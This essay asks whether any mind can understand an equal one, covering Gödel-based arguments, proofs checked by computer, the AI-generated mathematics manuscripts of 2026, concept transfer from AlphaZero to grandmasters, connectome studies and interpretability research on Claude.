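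C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), calling the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". His well-known counterexample is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas can't without contradicting himself. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that other people have a kind of mind Lucas lacked.

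The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Azarian, in *The Mind Is More Than A Machine*, quotes his conclusion that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound calculation procedure" to find out what is true. Penrose inferred that mathematical understanding is not calculation at all. But the word "knowably" leaves open that mathematicians might be using a sound procedure that nobody can know to be sound, or one that occasionally goes wrong. Penrose found both possibilities implausible, and he may be right, but Gödel's theorem does not exclude either. Azarian accepts the argument and writes that mathematicians find the truth of the unprovable sentence self-evident, but it can only be as evident as the consistency of the system.

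Lucas reported that almost every mathematical logician he asked confessed to thoughts like his. Those who later published on the question mostly disagreed with him. Raatikainen lists Hilary Putnam, George Boolos, Davis, Solomon Feferman and Stewart Shapiro among the critics who have found such arguments flawed, and agrees with them.

### A machine that cannot tell which machine it is

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf tried to find out what does follow from the theorems. Benacerraf, in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967, republished 2003), showed that three assumptions about a person and a machine cannot all be true. Suppose that Ann can prove only true statements, that she knows this, and that she has a machine's program in front of her. The assumptions are:

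1. Ann can prove that the machine contains basic arithmetic.
2. Ann can prove that she is able to prove everything the machine proves.
3. The machine can prove everything that Ann can, along with whatever follows from it by logic.

Because Ann proves only truths, what she proves is consistent, and she can prove this by the argument just given. By the second assumption, she can then prove that the machine is consistent too. The first assumption and the program let her state this as a sentence of arithmetic. By the third assumption, the machine can prove the same sentence. But by Gödel's second theorem, a machine that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Ann can prove everything the machine proves, so she would be inconsistent as well.

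Lucas would give up the third assumption and conclude that Ann can prove more than the machine. Benacerraf pointed out that Ann could just as well give up one of the other assumptions. She might be a machine whose program is too complicated for her to discover. Even if she met an exact copy of herself and read its program, she could not prove both that the copy contained arithmetic and that she could prove everything it could. Benacerraf remarked that such a machine could not obey the command "know thyself".

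Logicians have since made this conclusion precise. William Reinhardt showed that an ideal knower of arithmetic cannot know that any particular machine outputs exactly what the knower knows. In 2000 Timothy Carlson proved that such a knower can, without contradiction, know that it is some machine. Koellner (2018) uses their work to argue that Gödel's theorems do not establish what Lucas and Penrose claimed, even for an idealised mind that never errs.

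In *Satan stultified* (1968), his reply to Benacerraf, Lucas described his argument as a way to refute any specific claim a mechanist makes, and stressed that the mechanist has to make the claim first. This makes the argument more defensible but brings Lucas close to Benacerraf's position, because a mechanist who says "I am a machine, but I don't know which" has made no specific claim for Lucas to refute.

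Benacerraf doubted his own argument, which assumes Ann can prove that whatever she can prove is true. Let K be the sentence "Ann cannot prove K". If she could prove K, it would be true, so she couldn't prove it. Therefore she can't prove K. But that is K itself, and Ann can follow the reasoning, so she has proved K after all, which is a contradiction. Everyday talk of what a person "can prove", without reference to a fixed system, may therefore lead to contradiction even without any assumptions about machines.

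### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel gave his own interpretation in December 1951, in the Gibbs lecture to the American Mathematical Society. He imagined someone who writes down a set of axioms and rules, says that they are all certainly correct, and adds that they contain all of mathematics. This person contradicts himself, because if he perceives that the axioms and rules are correct, he also perceives that they are consistent, and their consistency is a mathematical truth that they cannot prove.

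Gödel concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems of arithmetic that no proof the mind can conceive will solve, or both. These problems concern whole-number solutions to equations such as x² − 2y² = 1. If the mind is a consistent machine, the statement that this machine is consistent is equivalent to a problem of this kind, and the mind can never prove it.

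Both parts of the disjunction could be true. Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine, but Feferman thought he stated only the disjunction because he did not feel he had a decisive proof. He also had no example of a problem that people can never solve. Koellner's *On the question of absolute undecidability* (2010) notes that Gödel was quick to say that the 1931 theorems do not provide one, since a statement that one system leaves open may follow from new axioms that mathematicians have good reason to accept.

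In the same lecture, Gödel considered a mind that is equivalent to a finite machine but cannot completely understand its own workings. He observed that such a mind would mistake its failure to understand itself for boundlessness. This would be much the same overconfidence that Turing suspected, although Gödel did not think our minds were like this.

### Minds that make mistakes

All these arguments treat the mind as a consistent system, but people contradict themselves. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years until Percy Heawood found the flaw. Turing said in a 1947 lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that is not expected to be infallible.

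A formal system that contains a contradiction can prove any statement, but people who contradict themselves don't go on to believe everything. Charlesworth imagines a colleague who once said that 91 is prime and then said that it isn't. Logic would allow him to infer that 4 is prime, but he won't, and nobody would dismiss him as incoherent. So a person is not much like a formal system, and the theorems do not apply directly.

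Gödel's theorems may not apply directly to a machine's opinions either. A simple program might call a number prime whenever none of the numbers from 2 to 9 divides it. It would do every division correctly and still print that 121, which is 11 times 11, is prime. The computer follows fixed rules, but its answers are not the theorems of a consistent system.

Lucas replied that our contradictions are like occasional malfunctions, and that a fallible, self-correcting machine would still be subject to the theorem. I think this was too quick, because the theorem applies only to a list that a program adds to and never removes anything from. If a machine sometimes withdraws statements, a program can list everything the machine has ever asserted, but that list may contain contradictions. The statements the machine will never withdraw might be consistent, but there may be no program that lists them.

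Human fallibility weakens both Lucas's argument and the argument that Gödel's theorems prevent people from knowing their own minds, because both treat human thought as a consistent formal system.

### Charlesworth's theorem

The computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth tried to find a limit that also applies to fallible minds. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (Charlesworth, 2019) explains a theorem that makes no assumption about how a mind reasons or how often it is right. It depends only on the mind's first answer to each question. The theorem shows that either no program can accurately reproduce these answers, or the mind cannot correctly answer whether a specific program will ever halt.

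The proof uses the same kind of diagonal argument as Turing's proof about the halting problem. Suppose a program M accurately reproduces Ann's answers. Then someone can write a program D that uses M to find out what Ann will say when asked whether D halts, then does the opposite. So Ann's first answer will be wrong, if she gives one at all.

Charlesworth concludes that human cognition can never fully comprehend its own answers. He adopts the computer scientist Donald Knuth's standard that we really understand something only when we can express it as a program. If no program reproduces our answers, we fall short of this standard. If one does, we cannot fully master the truth about that program. He extends the conclusion to any finite group of people working without outside help, which he says could never master a program that accurately simulated the group.

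The mathematics is sound, but the theorem sets a much narrower limit than it seems to. Charlesworth notes that it holds even for a rock, which gives no answers at all, so the limit can't be specific to minds. If Ann understands D and says that it halts, she then knows at once that D will run forever and can explain exactly why, but only her first answer counts. It seems odd to say that she doesn't comprehend the program. Knuth's standard is also too strict for the other half of the theorem. Physicists understand radioactive decay well, even though nobody can write a program that reproduces exactly when each atom in a lump of uranium will decay.

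Charlesworth published the theorem in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2016. He says *Computing Reviews* listed the article among the year's notable books and articles, which suggests interest in the theorem but doesn't mean that reviewers accept what he infers about human self-knowledge. He circulated the 2019 paper as a draft and invited comments.

### Self-proof and scientific explanation

The second theorem limits what equals can prove about each other. Two consistent formal systems of the kind Gödel studied cannot each prove the other consistent, although one may do so for the other. Suppose two such systems, S and T, each prove the other consistent. If S contained a contradiction, T could find it by searching and so prove S inconsistent. T also proves S consistent, so T would itself be inconsistent. S can reproduce this argument, and it proves that T is consistent, so S proves its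 own consistency. By the second theorem, S must then be inconsistent, and the same goes for T. Either system can still check any single proof that the other produces, line by line.

A mind that worked as a consistent formal system could not use its own rules to prove that they would never lead to a contradiction. This limits self-verification, but such a proof would be of little use, because an inconsistent system can also prove its own consistency. A mind that was unsure of its rules would therefore have no reason to trust a proof that relied on them.

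A science of the mind can explain how the brain recognises faces, or why people forget names, without proving that human beliefs are consistent. Gödel allowed in the Gibbs lecture that physiologists might one day establish from evidence that the brain is a machine, and even learn the exact structure of the part that does mathematics. In Benacerraf's example, Ann could have excellent evidence from brain scans, but no proof, that a certain program was hers. Lucas wrote that his argument "set no limits to scientific enquiry", though he expected that no mechanical explanation of the mind would ever be complete.

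The biologist Alfred Gierer (2008) was less optimistic. In *Brain, mind and limitations of a scientific theory of human consciousness*, he uses Gödel's theorem as an analogy to suggest that some features of consciousness that involve self-reference may be impossible to work out from the brain. He also argues that no procedure could read a person's intentions from the brain by testing every possible situation in turn. A computer made of all the matter in the universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ steps since the universe began, and a person's intentions cover more situations than that.

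But people rarely understand anything by testing every case. Anyone who knows long addition understands how to add any two 100-digit numbers, even though there are more than 10¹⁹⁹ such pairs. Gierer accepts that scientists can discover similarly general laws about the mind and brain, so his argument rules out only a method that would find every such law automatically.

Hofstadter also found Gödel's theorem suggestive as a metaphor for self-knowledge, but he warned against applying it literally. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he argued that the theorem may not prevent us from understanding in outline how brains produce minds, though our brains might simply be too weak to do so. He pointed out that a giraffe's brain is remarkably similar to ours and probably works on the same principles, yet a giraffe has no hope of understanding them. He thought humans might be slightly below the intelligence required,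 or already above it.

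## Whether tools and other people extend what we can understand

Hofstadter's giraffe would not understand brains even if it studied harder. This is an example of cognitive closure, in which a mind cannot form the concepts that a truth or theory requires. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that people have the same limitation when they try to understand how the brain produces consciousness.

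McGinn thought that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and that a differently built mind might find the explanation obvious. But he argued that we can't find this property through either introspection or the senses. Introspection makes us aware of our experiences but not of the brain. The senses, whatever instruments we add, show us a brain laid out in space, with no experience in it. He didn't think we could infer the property either, because scientists form ideas of unseen things by extending what they have observed, as when they picture molecules as very small objects. Extending our observations of the brain in this way would only lead us to more physical properties.

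The claim about inference is the weakest part of the argument. Physicists say electrons have a property called spin, which is not a small version of anything people had observed. An electron has to turn through 720 degrees, not 360, to return to its original state. Physicists reached this idea through mathematics, so we can form concepts more freely than McGinn supposed. He could answer that spin still explains only physical measurements, and that an idea linking the brain to experience would be a bigger step.

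The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can make progress on, from mysteries, which are beyond their abilities. He argues that intelligence is a biological ability like any other, and that whatever makes an animal good at some tasks makes it bad at others. Rats can learn complicated mazes, but he says they cannot learn one in which they must turn at the prime-numbered junctions. People are animals too, so he expects there are questions we cannot answer.

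This is a good reason to think we have limits, but it doesn't tell us where they are. Neither does a long record of failure. In 1850, after more than two thousand years of trying, nobody could explain why children resemble their parents.

### Representing a truth and being satisfied by it

Chomsky often uses a historical example that supports a weaker claim than McGinn's. Newton's law of gravitation predicts how the planets move, but Newton himself thought it absurd that one body could act on another through empty space. According to Chomsky, physicists never made this intelligible, and they gave up expecting to understand the world itself and settled for theories they could understand.

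A student can learn Newton's law in an afternoon, so people can represent it. They can state, use and test it, even if they never find it satisfying. In *The end of science?* (2020), Maarten Boudry, Michael Vlerick and Taner Edis distinguish this "representational access" from "imaginative understanding". They argue that people who believe in permanent mysteries often confuse the two. Most people cannot imagine what quantum mechanics describes, yet engineers use it to design computer chips.

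Satisfaction is also a poor measure of understanding. People feel they understand zippers until someone asks them to explain how one works, and a physicist may feel uneasy about a theory she can explain in detail.

### Dennett, notation and the universal explainer

Daniel Dennett attacked the idea of cognitive closure in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He pointed out that monkeys are not baffled by electrons, because they cannot understand questions about them, whereas people do understand questions about consciousness and free will. He also used Chomsky's own linguistics to argue against him. If knowing a language lets us understand endlessly many sentences, we should be able to understand the sentences of whichever possible book best explains consciousness.

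But a reader can understand every sentence of a book without understanding the book. Someone can follow the grammar of an advanced algebra textbook and look up every definition without seeing what the theorems are for. Most readers would get further with a teacher and several years to study it. Dennett's argument makes it doubtful that any explanation is beyond us in principle, but the book we need might still be too long or too hard for anyone to master.

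Boudry, Vlerick and Edis reply that people with instruments, notation and one another can understand more than an unaided brain can. Instruments can turn X-rays into pictures, but McGinn had already allowed for instruments. Notation is therefore the more important addition, because it can change which ideas a person can use. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues tested speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language with no words for exact numbers. The speakers could match a row of objects exactly when they could see it, but made mistakes when they had to remember it. Words for numbers seem to help people keep track of quantities, and without them people would probably do badly in Chomsky's prime-number maze as well.

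In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes the much stronger claim that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that anyone can explain. Part of his argument comes from the theory of computation. A person with enough time and paper can carry out the steps of any program, so no mind, however advanced, can perform a computation that such a person could not. Machines can add speed and memory. He thinks calling part of nature inexplicable amounts to believing in the supernatural.

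However, a person can carry out a program's steps without understanding what the program does. Searle could follow every rule in his Chinese room without learning any Chinese, even if the room as a whole understood the language. Deutsch's claim therefore needs a separate argument that people can also explain whatever they can compute.

Time and memory also limit what people can understand. An explanation might take longer than a lifetime to read. A reader also has to connect its parts, and the psychologist Nelson Cowan has estimated that people can hold only about four items in mind at once. They get around this by grouping items, as when a chess master sees a dozen pieces as two or three familiar formations. Learning useful groups takes years, and some subjects may not have any useful groups to learn.

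Deutsch could say that people will eventually enlarge their own brains. That might help them understand a fixed target, such as today's human brain, but it would help less with an equal that grew at the same rate.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians already rely on arguments that no individual has followed in full. The best-known example is the proof that four colours are enough for any flat map. Kempe had failed to prove this, but Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois succeeded in 1976, using more than 1,000 hours of computing.

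The strategy is easy to understand. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. If one of its countries has only three neighbours, shrinking that country until it disappears leaves a smaller map. Four colours must be enough for this map, because the original was the smallest that needed five. When the country is put back, it can have a colour that none of its three neighbours has. The original map then needs only four colours, so a smallest five-colour map can't contain such a country. Appel and Haken listed nearly 1,500 arrangements of countries and showed that a smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one of them. The computer confirmed that a more complicated version of the same reasoning rules out each arrangement.

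In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko complained that nobody had surveyed this proof, meaning gone through all of it and seen that it worked. He concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem partly by experiment, because they relied on a report of what a machine had done. He imagined Martian mathematicians who accept whatever a genius called Simon tells them and write "Simon says" as a step in their proofs, and he asked how appealing to a computer is different.

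Part of the answer is that people can examine the program and run it again on another machine. A proof short enough to survey can also be wrong, as Kempe's was.

Later work on the four-colour theorem mainly improved the verification of its proof. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues reduced the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a computer could check from beginning to end. Anyone who knows the strategy can explain why the theorem follows if all 633 cases work out, but nobody has a short explanation of why they all do.

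Mathematicians relied on one another in a similar way before they relied on computers. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra, fills more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors. Experts believed they had verified the whole proof and announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled in 2004 with more than 1,200 further pages.

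### How a computer checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean, one of the most widely used, accepts this short example:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that a + b equals b + a for any whole numbers a and b. The part after it is the proof, which applies an earlier theorem, `Nat.add_comm`, to a and b. A small program called the kernel fills a and b into the earlier theorem and compares the result with the statement. If someone wrote `Nat.add_comm b a`, the result would be b + a = a + b, and Lean would reject the proof because the two sides are swapped.

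Few people write long proofs at this level of detail. Most use commands called tactics, which work out the small steps. In an early example from OpenAI, a model had to show that f(x) differs from ax + b for some number x. It suggested 0 for x and left the arithmetic to a tactic. Tactics can be as complicated as their designers like, and a language model can choose which ones to use, because the kernel still checks every step they produce. A reader has to trust the kernel and the computer it runs on, but not the person or program that found the proof.

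Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it because the checker follows only one path. If a proof has 20 steps and there are ten possible moves at each, someone searching blindly faces 10²⁰ possible proofs, while someone checking the proof examines only 20 steps. Good mathematicians don't search blindly, and nobody has proved that finding a short proof must always be much harder than checking it. That question is closely tied to P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science.

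Ordinary mathematical writing leaves out many steps, which makes it much harder to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running a model on ten research problems and acknowledges that without expert review, it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct.

A proof assistant also cannot check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company's model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University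 of Cambridge found that the formal proof, written in Lean, does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, though not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, mathematicians who work through the paper are studying an argument that the computer did not check.

### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the results came from a fixed procedure that used, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*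 reports that a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all the results, whereas a large group of agents had worked on Navier–Stokes.

Some of the claims would be major discoveries if correct. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about what problems computers can solve even approximately, and an answer to an algebra question open since the 1940s. Mathematicians had confirmed neither when the article appeared.

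Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the AI's main results have Lean proofs. The article adds that a formal check doesn't establish that a result is new or important. The other 58% depend on human readers, and OpenAI has warned that some of those results could contain errors.

Readers found an error almost immediately. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a wrong sign, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 of the remaining 719 manuscripts.

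At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the formalised share at about 42%. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without Lean proofs. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve.

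Mathematicians disagreed about whether the manuscripts were worth reading. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the writing as AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it to him. Héctor Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the papers he looked at had better citations of other people's work. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release had opened a new era. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

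Hindustan Times describes the papers that AI companies have released in recent months as "almost impenetrable to human minds". Bad writing may be part of the difficulty, since OpenAI had people edit the manuscript on one famous problem to make it easier to read. Specialists who can't follow a paper within weeks may also still understand it eventually, as mathematicians have often needed years to absorb another person's difficult proof.

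Length is another obstacle. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, has a sound mathematical foundation. The company has not released the 1,147-page proof, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before publishing it. Reading it at an hour a page would take one person more than six months of full-time work.

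People can use machine-made mathematics more quickly than this. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that in May its model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and that the disproof has already inspired further work. This suggests that some mathematicians learned from the disproof, though people can also build on a result without following its proof.

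### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn ideas from a machine comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without seeing human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) recovered many human chess concepts from the numbers inside its network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev et al., 2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

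When AlphaZero considers a position, it compares many possible lines of play. At each step, the network represents the position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues took the line that AlphaZero preferred, with lists z₁⁺, z₂⁺ and so on, and a worse line that it rejected, with lists z₁⁻, z₂⁻ and so on. They then looked for a list of weights, v, such that

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t.

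The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, so v measures something the better line has more of. The method makes the sum of the weights' sizes as small as possible, which makes most of them zero and leaves out irrelevant details. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something.

To find the useful concepts among the candidates, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if the training helped, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could describe these concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

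Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a three-stage experiment. Each first tried to solve puzzles covering three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next they saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, but no names or verbal explanations of the concepts. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

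| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing solutions | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. The result is tentative because there were only four players, and the researchers note that the solutions may simply have encouraged them to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero moves would have helped to test this. An earlier version of the program learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions, but that does not show how people learn.

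One puzzle illustrates what they had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that advance, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

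Anyone who follows this explanation understands the move and can work out what would change if the pawn were elsewhere. The concept behind the move is harder to identify. In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice. The grandmaster could explain what the queen move achieved, but Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the two examples have in common for AlphaZero. The players may therefore have understood individual plans and become better at spotting similar ones without learning AlphaZero's concept.

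### Whether a community understands or only verifies

A group can know things that none of its members could establish alone. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment or vouched for every part of it. We would naturally say that the group understood the experiment, because each part had an author who could explain it and the authors could question one another. If a detector gave strange readings, whoever understood the detector could explain the fault, and others could work out how it affected the result.

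This suggests that a community understands a result, in the sense of being able to explain it, if its members can together explain the parts and how they fit, even if nobody can do all of this alone. The physicists met this standard, and so do the mathematicians who work on finite simple groups, at least while enough experts are alive. Mathematicians come close with the four-colour theorem, because they understand the strategy and the program that carries it out, but they can say only that each individual case worked. If nobody can follow a manuscript, the community can't explain its result, and has verified it only if Lean has accepted the proof.

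If the machine counts as a member of the community, then the community could understand a proof that no person understood, provided that the machine could answer questions about the proof's parts and explain what would go wrong if an assumption changed. Its explanations would need checking because they might be plausible but unsound, and a proof assistant can only check the proof itself.

The mathematician Terence Tao hopes that in what he calls "big mathematics", people will do the creative parts and AI will do most of the technical labour (*IEEE Spectrum*, quoted in Willison, 2026). A community that worked this way would probably understand its results, because people would supply the main ideas. The October manuscripts don't fit this plan, since the model appears to have supplied many of the ideas as well.

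In none of these cases has anyone shown that people are unable to represent the truth involved. The chess experiment suggests that the best players can learn at least some of what a stronger machine knows, once researchers have found suitable examples. For now, readers' time is the scarcest resource. If one specialist needed a month to understand each of the 372 families of results, the whole collection would take 31 years of work, while the model used about three hours of computing for an average result. Unless people or machines find faster ways to explain such proofs, people will understand a shrinking share of the mathematics they can rely on.

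## How far brains and neural networks have been understood

If no mind can fully understand its equal, as step 4 of the argument claims, scientists should eventually get stuck when they study human brains or the most capable neural networks. They are stuck in places, but a failure supports the claim only if it happens because the system is as capable as the people studying it. Researchers also struggle to understand systems far less capable than they are.

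### A worm and a fly

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and the adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published a diagram of how these neurons connect, which they had traced from electron-microscope images of thin slices of the worm. Researchers now call such a diagram a connectome.

The worm's connectome can help predict which cells matter for a behaviour. In 2017 Gang Yan and colleagues analysed it mathematically and predicted that a neuron called PDB, whose function nobody knew, plays a part in movement. When they killed the cell with a laser, the worms moved differently.

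Predicting the neurons' activity is harder, because the diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or whether it makes the next neuron more or less active. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The responses often differed from what the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

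In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule, adding up its incoming signals and firing when the total is high enough. When they activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar, the simulation predicted which other neurons would respond and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. Experiments on living flies supported these predictions.

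Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used the wiring of the fly's visual system in another way. They didn't know the strengths of the connections, so they built a network with the same wiring and set the strengths by training it to detect motion. The activity of its simulated cells agreed with measurements from many earlier experiments on real flies.

These successes concern particular circuits. Shiu's simulation starts with no neurons firing and leaves out hormones and learning, so it can predict that tasting sugar will trigger feeding movements but not what a particular fly will do at a given time.

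The worm C. elegans has a far simpler nervous system than ours, with a wiring diagram that would fit in a book. After forty years, researchers still can't use that diagram to work out everything the worm does. They lack some of the measurements and a general method for getting from a wiring diagram to an explanation.

### A chip that people already understood

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) removed the first of these problems. It studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. An early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect, which made it possible to simulate each one exactly. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip as it started three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then analysed the recordings the way neuroscientists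 analyse recordings from brains.

Neuroscientists often learn what part of a brain does by seeing what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording tried this on a chip, disabling its transistors one by one and checking whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 1,565 made no difference. The other 385 mattered for some games but not others. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is specific to that game, but it only does a small job, such as part of an addition, that the game happens to need while starting.

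They also looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as neuroscientists look for cells that respond to light. They found several, but none was directly involved in setting the brightness. They then used a statistical test to infer which regions of the chip influenced which others, and it got some connections right and others wrong. For Pitfall, it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, on the chip's other small stores of data.

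Jonas and Kording acknowledge that having the chip run games made it harder to understand. If it had repeated a single sum, disabling transistors would have revealed more about what each one does. A brain also differs from a chip in many ways, so methods that fail on a chip may work better on a brain.

In two of the four senses, Jonas and Kording understood the chip from the start, because they had a full description and could predict its behaviour by simulating it. Their methods did not produce the explanation that engineering students routinely learn, which begins with the chip fetching an instruction from memory, decoding it and sending numbers to a circuit that adds them. The study therefore shows that people can have every measurement of a system they are able to understand and still not find the explanation. It does not support the idea that some systems are beyond human understanding.

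### From neurons to features

Researchers who study a neural network are in much the same position as Jonas and Kording. They can read every number in it, run it again on the same text, and change one number to see what happens. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, is therefore not limited by a lack of access.

One reason language models are hard to understand is that a single unit, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens partly because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. To separate these concepts, *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced a method with five main steps.

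1. Train a second, "replacement" model to imitate part of the original. It has far more units, but only a few are active at any time. These units, called features, tend to respond to one recognisable thing each.
2. Label each feature by reading passages of text that make it active.
3. Run the model on one prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the next word. The result is a network of causes called an attribution graph.
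4. Remove the features that contribute little, and group those with similar meanings.
5. Go back to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement, which only approximates the original.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, using a replacement with 30 million features. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento.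 If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, this change should not have produced California's capital. The researchers also found a direct link between Dallas and Austin, working alongside the two-step route.

The researchers also found that Claude sometimes plans its rhymes. When it had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word. It ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans.

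Findings like these can raise someone's opinion of a machine, whereas Turing expected an explanation to lower it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), for example, cites one of Lindsey and colleagues' medical examples as evidence that Claude's internal connections mirror those between a disease and its symptoms. Claude read about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain below the ribs, and suggested asking about problems with her vision. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, were active although the text never mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude instead suggested asking about her appetite, which would be relevant to the other diagnosis it had represented, a gallbladder problem.

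The example is a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues were less sure about a harder one, in which a man was short of breath. Claude sensibly suggested asking him about chest pain, but they couldn't tell from the graph whether Claude had compared how likely chest pain was under each possible diagnosis.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test of an explanation because people know several ways to do it. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95, and the attribution graph shows two main routes to the answer.

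One route estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers in roughly the right range activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates another for a sum near 92.

The other route finds the last digit. It has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which works like an entry in a memorised table and activates a feature for totals ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two routes together determine the answer.

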